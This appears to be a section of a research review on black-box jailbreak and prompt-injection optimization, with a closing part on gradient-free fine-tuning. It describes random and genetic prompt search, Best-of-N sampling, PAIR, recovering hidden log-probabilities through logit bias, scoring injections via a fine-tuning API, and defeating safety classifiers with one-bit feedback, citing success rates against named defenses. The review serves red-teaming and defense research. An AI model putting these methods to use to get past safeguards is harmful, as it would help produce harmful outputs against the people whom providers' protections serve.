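### How much of the success comes from the starting prompt

Several of the results above suggest that the low query counts depend heavily on the starting prompt. A search that needs 200 trials from a good template may need vastly more from an ordinary request, or may never succeed.

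The clearest case is GPT-4o, where random search on top of the general template achieved almost nothing. A template adapted to that model succeeded on 72% of requests before any search, and random search raised this to 100%. The query counts also leave out some searching that people did. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned the template's rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and refined the GPT-4o version by hand while watching the model's log-probabilities.

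The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had a similar head start. Hayase and colleagues began with an input that repeats the target string, which worked immediately for 28% of the strings. When they reran the search for the first 20 strings, starting from random tokens, it succeeded on only two. They note that in image attacks, by contrast, the starting point barely affects the outcome.

The searches also contributed, however. On Llama 3 8B, random search raised the template's success rate from 0% to 100%. But an experiment that always includes the template can't show how well the search would have done alone. Its results also aren't directly comparable with those of GCG, which starts from a meaningless string.

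Random search can work much better when it has fewer tokens to choose from. Andriushchenko and colleagues won a 2024 competition to recover secret trigger phrases that the organizers had planted in five Llama 2 models. Random search over the full vocabulary was very inefficient, since there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. By comparing the models' weights, the team cut the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 likely tokens for four models and 480 for the fifth. With 50 tokens there are about 3 × 10⁸ possible triggers, and plain random search then did better than the runner-up. Using gradients to guide the search on some of the models improved the score only slightly. But the shortlist came from the weights, which someone with only API access doesn't have.

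### Genetic search over prompts

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts, scores them, and builds the next generation by splicing the best ones together and making random changes. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper used one in *Open Sesame!* (2023) to look for universal jailbreaks without gradients. AutoDAN, from the same year, recombines pieces of sentences so the result still reads like ordinary text.

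Natural-sounding prompts are harder to filter out, but they give less precise control. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN to their exact-string task on Vicuna 7B, giving it access to the same loss as their own attack. It produced 1 of the 574 strings in one mode and none in the other, using about a quarter as many queries as their attack and a much longer suffix. AutoDAN was designed to stop the model from refusing, so this test is weak evidence of its value for ordinary jailbreaks. But it shows that a method can be good at getting past refusals and still be a poor general optimizer.

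### Finding the suffix on a different model

Zou and colleagues had mixed results when they transferred jailbreak suffixes from open models to commercial ones. Hayase and colleagues tested whether transfer could make a model output exact strings. They optimized inputs with GCG on one model and sent them to another in four pairings, two of them between the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna. The second model never produced the target string.

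The same surrogates became useful once the attacker could also query the target. When Vicuna 13B proposed swaps and Vicuna 7B scored them, Vicuna 7B produced 38.8% of the strings. Even with a budget of 256,000 evaluations, this was about half the ceiling of 79.1%, reached when Vicuna 7B served as its own surrogate. How well one model works as a surrogate for another can be hard to predict. Vicuna 13B was nearly as good a surrogate for Vicuna 33B as Vicuna 33B itself, but Vicuna 7B was a poor surrogate for both.

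A surrogate can be useful even if the suffixes found on it transfer poorly. The version of Mistral 7B that Hayase and colleagues used had no safety training, so finding a suffix that jailbroke it would have been meaningless. The model could still be used to estimate which inputs made a given string more likely.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also used transfer to attack Claude, whose API didn't give them log-probabilities to optimize. They used random search to find a suffix on GPT-4, then sent it to Claude with their template, allowing up to 100 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on at least 96% of requests to Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. The suffix may have contributed little, since a single attempt with it succeeded on 90% of requests to Claude 2.0, while the same template succeeded on 92% in a test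 that involved no search.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere released a broader test, in which they attacked 12 published defenses (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Reported attack success rates against most of these defenses had been near zero. Some of the defenses aim to stop jailbreaks, and others aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email or web page, that the model reads while working for someone else.

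They used four kinds of attack:

- **Gradient:** GCG, as Zou and colleagues described it.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model proposes an input, sees the response and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights toward whatever scored best.
- **Search:** an evolutionary algorithm in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
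- **Human:** a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

In the table, a pair of figures gives the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then with GPT-5 Mini as the defended model.

| Defense | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | 99%, 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95%, 69% |
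| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | As above | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90%, 81% |
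| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 94%, 75% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71%, 49% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90%, 56% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 89%, 71% |

Without any defense, the search succeeded on 100% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% with GPT-5 Mini. Successful attacks took a median of 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini. The defenses Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini further. Against another defense, MELON, on Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacking model had a full description of how MELON works.

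The experiment shows that attackers didn't need gradients to break 11 of the 12 defenses. It does not settle whether gradients are the stronger tool, because only RPO faced both kinds of attack, and the two results, 98% and 96%, are effectively tied and close to 100%. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work on the wording directly. A likely reason is that a language model's rewrites are already sensible sentences aimed at the defense, so a much larger share of them help than of random token swaps.

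The attacks also used different feedback. Against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack used scores based on the log-probability of the wanted output. The search relied mostly on the target's answers and a rating from 1 to 10 by another model. Apart from that rating, it used numerical scores only from the filters. Its results are therefore at least as relevant to text-only access as to access with scores.

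Scores could also be misleading. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times. This exploited the model's tendency to copy and revealed nothing about the defense, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

As a group, people did better than the search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of an algorithm whose results varied widely between runs. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best reached 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most human attempts failed. On GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the scenario.

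### Comparisons on equal terms

*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) states the usual view that black-box attacks are weaker because they lack gradients, but its results suggest that the attack's goal also matters. After 100 steps on Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 39% of requests and the paper's new attack on about 96%, though both used gradients. GCG pushes the model toward a fixed opening, which suits Llama 3 badly because its answers usually begin differently. The new attack aims for any answer that a safety classifier would rate as unsafe. Choosing a better goal thus more than doubled the success rate without any change in access. The result also shows that gradient search can do very well without a hand-written template.

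To isolate the search, *Claudini* (2026) gave 33 published attacks the same amount of computation on five open models and removed the templates, prepared starting points and judges. Each attack had to find a 15-token input that would make the model output 10 random tokens. Persuasive wording can't help with random targets, so the results depend only on the optimizer. By the formula for computation in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), the gradient takes only a few percent of the computation in a GCG step with 128 candidates, so attacks given equal computation also get a nearly equal number of trials.

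GCG reached an average loss of 4.43, where lower is better, compared with 10.51 for the genetic algorithm from *Open Sesame!* and 12.33 for the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. This is the strongest evidence that gradients help, and it fits the suspicion that much of the random search's earlier success came from its template. But having a gradient wasn't sufficient, since PEZ and GBDA, the two gradient methods that Zou and colleagues had found useless on exact strings, finished at about 11, worse than the genetic algorithm.

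The test has its own bias. *Claudini* warns that a low-ranked attack isn't necessarily weak in practice, because the test removes features that many of these methods depend on. The test's random target tokens are also harder to produce than an answer the model could naturally give. And the list of 33 leaves out Hayase and colleagues' surrogate-free attack, which had performed about as well as GCG on Vicuna.

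In *Pair-Aware Optimization* (October 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues compared gradient and zeroth-order search in a setting closer to real attacks, trying to make AI agents carry out harmful tool calls. They gave every method white-box access, the same 25-token length and the same neutral starting string of repeated letters. The gradient method shortlists token swaps much as GCG does. The zeroth-order method draws tokens for each position from a probability distribution, scores the resulting strings by the log-probability of the wanted tool call, and shifts the distribution toward the tokens in the highest-scoring strings. They also combined the two, using one method on the first 10 tokens and the other on the remaining 15.

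AgentHarm, in the table, consists of harmful requests from the user, and InjecAgent of prompt injections hidden in the output of a tool.

| Test and model | Gradients only | Zeroth-order only | Gradients, then zeroth-order | Zeroth-order, then gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 50% | 60% | 89% |
| AgentHarm, Qwen3 8B | 86% | 78% | 86% | 93% |
| InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 57% | 55% | 100% |
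| InjecAgent, Qwen3 8B | 4% | 2% | 3% | 34% |

Used alone, the two methods score within ten points of each other in every comparison, and the zeroth-order search does better in one. Each figure comes from 100 to 176 cases, so chance could explain much of these gaps. The methods also minimized slightly different losses, so the gradient isn't the only difference between the first two columns. Both models are small and open, and we don't know how the methods would compare on a frontier model.

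The last column matters more for someone with only an API. Broad zeroth-order exploration followed by gradient refinement beat either method alone in all four tests, by 30 points or more in three of them. Xu and colleagues credit this partly to keeping several candidates from the first stage and choosing among them only after refining each one with gradients. So an API attacker who matches a pure gradient search may still be well behind an attacker who has the weights and can use both methods.

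## Does hiding scores and shortening outputs stop the search?

Hiding scores has made some searches much harder, but it has rarely stopped them. Attackers have recovered hidden scores through other features of the same API, and when an API returns only text, that text can often guide a search. How much a restriction hinders attackers also depends on their goal, because getting one harmful answer takes much less feedback than finding an input that works every time.

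### Recovering a score that the API leaves out

Hayase and colleagues used logit bias to recover log-probabilities that OpenAI's API had left out. Two 2024 papers develop general methods for doing this: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta).

Let z_i be the hidden logit of the token the attacker cares about, and z_R the logit of a reference token, the one the model ranks first. The attacker adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it into the short list that the API returns. If S is the new sum in the softmax formula, the API returns these two log-probabilities:

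y_i = z_i + B − log S

y_R = z_R − log S

The attacker doesn't know S, which depends on every token in the vocabulary. But it appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose B is 15 and the API returns −0.5 for token i and −1.0 for the reference token. The difference between their logits is −0.5 + 1.0 − 15 = −14.5, so without the bias, token i is about two million times less likely than the reference token. One more query without a bias gives the reference token's probability, from which token i's can be calculated.

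If the API returns five log-probabilities, one query can reveal four hidden logits. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering the probabilities of all the tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary would take 25,000 queries. OpenAI's API seemed to switch at random between slightly different versions of its output, and with four versions the estimate rises to 133,000. A jailbreak search needs far fewer queries, because it only has to score the tokens of the target opening.

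The recovered logits also revealed some of the model's weights. The last layer of a language model turns a list of h numbers into a logit for every token, where h might be 4,096 and the vocabulary 100,000. The logits can therefore vary in only h independent directions, and an attacker who collects more than h full sets can work out both h and the last layer, up to a linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues did this for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. An input gradient depends on every layer, so an attacker can't compute it from the last layer alone.

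### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, by stopping logit bias from affecting log-probabilities.

Hiding scores made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. At a temperature of zero, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. The attacker can raise the bias on token i until the model outputs it, and the smallest bias needed equals the gap between token i's logit and the highest logit. Each query can halve the range of possible values, so the attacker can find a gap between 0 and 100 to within 0.1 in about ten queries, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

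The table gives the average cost that Carlini and colleagues measured for recovering every logit when the API accepts a logit bias.

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| The highest log-probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No log-probabilities, testing one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No log-probabilities, testing many tokens together | 3.7 | 18.0 |

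Hiding the log-probabilities increased the number of queries needed per logit about 15-fold, from 0.25 to 3.7. The third row is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one token's score, because that attacker can't spread the queries across other tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that removing logit bias would be an effective defense, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and control what the model writes. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack didn't work on Claude.

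OpenAI has gone further since at least the GPT-5 series by withholding log-probabilities whenever its models reason. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error that callers get when they request log-probabilities from a reasoning model.

Where log-probabilities are still available, they can reveal details of the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to identify the number format of a model's logits. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a compact format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If a search raised a logit in that range by less than one step, the score might not change.

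### Estimating a probability from text

When an API returns only text, the attacker can still estimate how likely the model is to comply by sending the same input repeatedly and counting the compliant answers. If the true probability is p, the share of compliant answers in n samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error r, and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

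For p = 0.01 and a relative error of 10%, the estimate takes 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 queries. It takes only 100 for p = 0.5, but almost a million for p = 0.0001. The estimate therefore needs the most queries at the start of a search, when the model almost always refuses.

A search has to repeat this measurement for many candidate inputs. Distinguishing a success rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a gap of two standard deviations, takes about 1,200 samples of each input. If one random edit in a hundred doubled the success rate, each improvement would take about 120,000 queries, compared with about 100 if exact scores were available. An attacker could reduce the number of queries by dropping poor candidates early, but the difference would still be large.

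However, these numbers overstate the protection. Someone who sends 9,900 queries, each with a 1% chance of success, gets about 99 harmful answers, the first after about 100 queries. Precise estimates matter for building a dependable or universal jailbreak, but an attacker who wants a single answer can keep asking without measuring anything.

### Repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested how well an attacker can do by repeating a harmful request with random superficial changes, such as altered capitalization. The method sends one version after another to the model and stops when one gets a harmful answer or after N versions. Earlier responses don't affect later attempts, so the only feedback it uses is whether an attempt succeeded.

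They tried it on 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each. It succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unmodified request had succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. With only 100 versions, it still succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a total cost of $9, and on 41% to Claude.

With 500 attempts per request, randomly changing the request produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending it unmodified. But the successful versions usually weren't reliable jailbreaks. When the researchers sent them again, only about 20% of the answers were harmful.

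Some details of the experiment favor the attacker. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand but counted any answer that contained relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. They also turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, since an attacker would do the same. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

The way success grew with N may be more lasting. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly followed a power law,

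−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. At that rate, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53, and the law would predict 88% success at N = 100,000. When the team fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the result for text attacks at 10,000, they were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

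It's not obvious why a power law should appear, a puzzle taken up in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For a single request with a fixed chance p of success per attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. But a benchmark averages over requests of very different difficulty. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be

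∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

which is close to a power law with b = 1. The easy requests fall quickly, and the remaining failures are increasingly concentrated among the hard ones. A real benchmark has a larger share of very hard requests than this example, so b is smaller and progress is slower.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the pattern isn't a true power law, because b changes with N. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, so b slowly rises as N grows. With five fitted numbers per language model, Biroli predicted success at N = 10,000 from experiments with N up to 100. The tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Most of them added noise to the model's internal input vectors, which an API user can't do, though the same structure held for changes to characters.

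If Biroli is right, a provider that extrapolates with a fixed power law will underestimate a persistent attacker. Earlier data also suggest this, since the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to jailbreak.

Repeated sampling also works better from a good starting point, as random search on log-probabilities did. When Hughes and colleagues added a long series of example exchanges before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of versions needed for 74% success fell from about 6,000 to 274.

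### Attacker models that rewrite the prompt

Best-of-N ignores what the model writes when it refuses. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced, gives those refusals to a second language model and asks it for a better attempt. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
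3. A judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the prompt, answer and verdict go back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt.

The judge's verdict may be only a yes or no, but the target model's answer can contain far more information. A refusal often identifies the part of the request that caused it, and a partial answer shows how much of the request the model complied with. An attacker model can use both, so removing log-probabilities does not weaken this method.

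Its proposals are also sensible sentences, which probably helps explain why the similar search by Nasr and colleagues needed so few queries.

To cut off this feedback, a provider would have to make refusals uninformative, for example by returning the same short message every time. Customers with legitimate requests would then find it harder to learn why they were refused.

### Asking the target model to compare two inputs

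The target model can also supply the feedback itself. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, ran a random search without scores or a helper model. At each step, they randomly changed part of an adversarial suffix and asked the target whether the old or new version was closer to the attacker's goal. They kept the new version if the target chose it.

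Asking the model to rate a single input didn't work. The test altered a picture to make Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model with visible logits, misidentify it. When asked for its confidence on a scale of 1 to 100, the model nearly always gave one of a few values, such as 5 or 95. Small steps toward misidentification left the rating unchanged, so it couldn't guide the search.

Comparisons were much more useful, and a random search needs only a ranking. When Qwen chose the new picture, that picture was usually better according to the logits too, and the wrong approvals happened mainly when the two pictures were nearly equal. Qwen rejected real improvements more often, but that only slows the search.

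The next table shows jailbreak results for 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries per request. The log-probability column reports a rerun of the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and both methods started with prompt templates from that work.

| Target | Before search | With log-probabilities | With comparisons | Mean queries, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
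| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

On GPT-4.1 mini, the comparison attack did better than the log-probability attack, even though a comparison can't contain more information than exact scores for both inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the attacks' goals. The log-probability attack pushes the model toward an agreeable opening, which may trigger its defenses, while a request to compare two prompts looks less harmful. Huang and colleagues also found that the choice of goal matters.

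The template mattered less here than in the earlier random searches. When the team started from a random suffix instead, success on Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 100%, and the average number of queries rose only from 15.2 to 16.6. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, success fell from 100% to 78%, and the average rose from 12.5 to 27.9.

Comparisons also did about as well as log-probabilities for prompt injection. On GPT-4o, they succeeded in 75.0% of cases, compared with 76.8% for log-probabilities. On GPT-4o mini, they succeeded in 87.5%, compared with 85.7%. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, which doesn't offer log-probabilities, comparisons raised the success rate from 26.8% to 62.5%.

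For images, however, losing the scores usually made a large difference. The attack had 1,000 queries to make small changes to each of 57 pictures, and it succeeded if the model no longer recognized the main object.

| Target | With comparisons | With log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 45.6% |
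| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% |

Zhang and colleagues claim that larger and more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. Results from the Qwen models support this. The smallest one always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers were useless to the search. In the jailbreak test, the attack also needed about half as many queries on Llama 3.1 70B as on the 8B version.

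The rest of the evidence is weaker. The two Llama models in the image test differ by a single picture out of 57. Attacks fooled GPT-5 mini less often than GPT-4o mini (35.1% against 50.8%) and Claude Opus 4 less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 (26.3% against 45.6%). The jailbreak results for Claude are also in the opposite direction, falling from 100% on Sonnet 3.5 to 40% on the newer Sonnet 4. A more capable model may give an attacker better directions, but its developer may also have trained it to resist attacks better.

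The method fails if the target refuses to make the comparison. GPT-4o mini consistently refused in the jailbreak test, so the search had no signal. Developers could train other models to refuse as well, though they would need to avoid blocking ordinary requests to compare two texts.

It's also unclear how much the comparisons contributed to the fastest jailbreaks. An attack that succeeds after five queries has tried only a few edits, and the Best-of-N results show that random variation alone can sometimes get a harmful answer. Separating the two effects would require rerunning the search with random choices in place of the model's preferences. An attack on Google's Gemini models included such a control.

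### A score from the fine-tuning service

A provider that hides scores in its main API can still reveal them through its fine-tuning API, which usually reports the training loss so that customers can see whether training is working. This loss is much the same quantity that an attacker tries to minimize when searching for adversarial inputs.

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used Gemini's fine-tuning service to score candidate prompt injections. They uploaded each candidate as a training example, paired with the output they wanted, and set the learning rate so low that training barely changed the model. The reported loss therefore showed roughly how likely the original model was to produce that output when given the candidate. The service returned the losses in shuffled order, but the shuffle was the same every time, so the team could approximately undo it.

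The loss was a noisy score that followed the log-probabilities almost perfectly for long target outputs and less closely for short ones. Even for short outputs, the candidate with the lowest loss was usually among the best few.

The researchers tested the attack on 40 human-written prompt injections, adding 20 optimized tokens before and after each one. They ran 45 rounds per injection, with two fine-tuning requests per round and 1,000 candidates in each request. In the control, they replaced the reported losses with random numbers and left everything else the same.

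| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The losses raised success by about 20 percentage points over the random control on both models, but the control alone achieved a little under half of the total improvement. One reason is that the team kept the best result from all the rounds for each injection, so even an unguided search had many chances to succeed. Comparing a search only with its starting prompt can therefore overstate how much the feedback helped.

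Each attack used 90 fine-tuning requests to score 90,000 candidates. Time was the main burden, at about 15 hours per injection for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning then, so the attacker paid only for testing the results, which came to less than $10 for all the attacks.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate, so training could no longer leave the model almost unchanged. It also raised the minimum batch size from one example to four, which stops customers from matching a reported loss to a single input.

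These limits also apply to ordinary customers. Small learning rates often make training more stable, and the best setting depends on the size of the dataset, so developers lose some control over the quality of their models. For this reason, Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting the settings is a good general solution, though they didn't measure how much it harms legitimate training. A provider can also remove the service, as OpenAI is doing with its own, but then customers lose the whole feature.

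### One bit per query

At the lowest level of access, a simple search has nothing to follow if the provider blocks every version of a request.

Even this may not stop a well-resourced attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that used one-bit feedback to defeat the classifiers guarding two models. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Claude Sonnet 4.5's Constitutional Classifiers, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's input classifier.

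Davies and colleagues had better conditions than most attackers would. They spent months developing the method and used accounts that the providers had exempted from bans. They also used a separate jailbreak, found by people, to overcome the models' own refusals, so the automated search only had to get past the classifiers.

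## Does gradient-free training of a model's weights work from outside an API?

Gradient-free training of a model's weights doesn't work from outside an API, because it has to run altered copies of the model and an API runs only the provider's version. The searches described so far avoid this problem because they change only the input. Since 2023, several groups have trained weights without computing gradients, and on some tasks the results rival ordinary fine-tuning.

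### MeZO and its two forward passes

Fine-tuning normally takes far more memory than running a model, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, the gradient, and, with the popular optimizer Adam, running averages of past gradients. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, took about 12 times as much memory as running it.

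Their alternative, MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer), applies the two-point estimator to the weights θ. Each step works like this:

1. Draw a random number for every weight, and call the whole list z.
2. Add εz to the weights, where ε is small, and run a batch of training examples to get the loss ℓ₊.
3. Subtract 2εz and run the same examples again to get ℓ₋.
4. Add εz to restore the weights, then change them to θ − η · [(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/2ε] · z, where η is the learning rate.

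The list z has one number for each weight, so storing it would double the memory. MeZO stores only a seed, the starting number for a random number generator, and regenerates the same z from it whenever z is needed. Training then takes about as much memory as inference. On one 80 GB graphics processor, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while the limit with Adam was 2.7 billion.

Storing the fine-tuned model also takes little space, because anyone with the original weights can rebuild it from the seed and one number per step. For 20,000 steps on a 66-billion-weight model, the seed and numbers take up less than 0.1 MB.

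On OPT-13B, the best version of MeZO came within one percentage point of Adam, or beat it, on 7 of 11 language tasks. It did much worse on some of the others. On CB, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 69.6% and Adam scored 83.9%. MeZO could also train directly on accuracy, which has no useful gradient, but the usual loss gave better results in all five tests.

MeZO ran for 20,000 steps in these experiments and Adam for 625, a ratio of 32. The worst-case bounds allow for a slowdown proportional to the number of weights, which would be 13 billion. Malladi and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem that replaces the number of weights with the effective rank of the Hessian,

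r = tr(H) / L

where H is an upper bound on the Hessian near the current weights and L is its largest curvature. They prove that the slowdown relative to gradient training grows with r, and the number of weights doesn't appear. The earlier calculation for a single random direction gives the same result, since its guaranteed gain of L/(tr(H) + 2L) equals 1/(r + 2). The rank is small when only a few directions curve much.

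The theorem assumes a low effective rank but doesn't prove that any particular language model has one. Malladi and colleagues argue that pretraining makes a low effective rank plausible. In their preliminary tests, MeZO worked only when they phrased each training example as a prompt, so that the new task resembled the text prediction the model had already learned.

### Evolution strategies on all the weights

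MeZO mostly minimizes the loss on fixed text. For reasoning tasks, developers often have only a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard way to train on rewards is reinforcement learning. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely.

Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), and applied it to every weight of models with billions of them. Each step draws N random vectors ε_i and builds N altered models with weights θ + σε_i. Each altered model answers a batch of problems and earns an average reward R_i. The update is

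θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i, with Z_i = (R_i − μ_R)/σ_R

where μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the N rewards. The original model, called the parent, therefore moves toward the copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

Earlier work on evolution strategies had used populations of thousands, but here N was only 30. Common settings are σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Over 500 steps, training builds 15,000 altered models, and each answers 200 problems, for a total of three million answers.

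The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Qiu and colleagues reported that their evolution strategy outperformed established implementations of reinforcement learning. Later papers reported closer results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had the reinforcement learning method GRPO ahead, while *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) had the evolution strategy slightly ahead. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) and *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) also ran the evolution strategy on Countdown, but to test other ideas.

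| Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% | Abdi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 37.6% | Abdi and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, 100 steps | 75.1% | 74.5% | Hoy and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, 300 steps | 78.6% | 74.5% | Hoy and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.5% to 35.3% | – | *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | – | *Dominant-Layer ZO* |

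Scores are mainly comparable within a row. Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 53% in one set of experiments and about 30% in another, although both used a population of 30 and 200 training problems. The lowest figure, 28.5%, came from the original authors' code. Details of the setup can evidently matter more than the choice between the two methods. Still, the evolution strategy clearly improved both Qwen3 4B, which started at 20.5%, and Qwen3 8B, which started at 29.2%.

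### EGGROLL's cheap perturbations

Building a separate copy of a large model for each member of the population is slow. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced the cost with a method called EGGROLL. A model's weights are mostly arranged in matrices, and the usual perturbation of an m × n matrix needs mn random numbers. EGGROLL instead draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns, and uses

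E = AB^T / √r

as the perturbation. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 1, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. All members of the population can share the main matrix multiplication and add their own small corrections, which made training about a hundred times faster at large population sizes. Each perturbation is restricted to rank r, but the update averages many of them and can have a rank as high as Nr, up to the size of the matrix.

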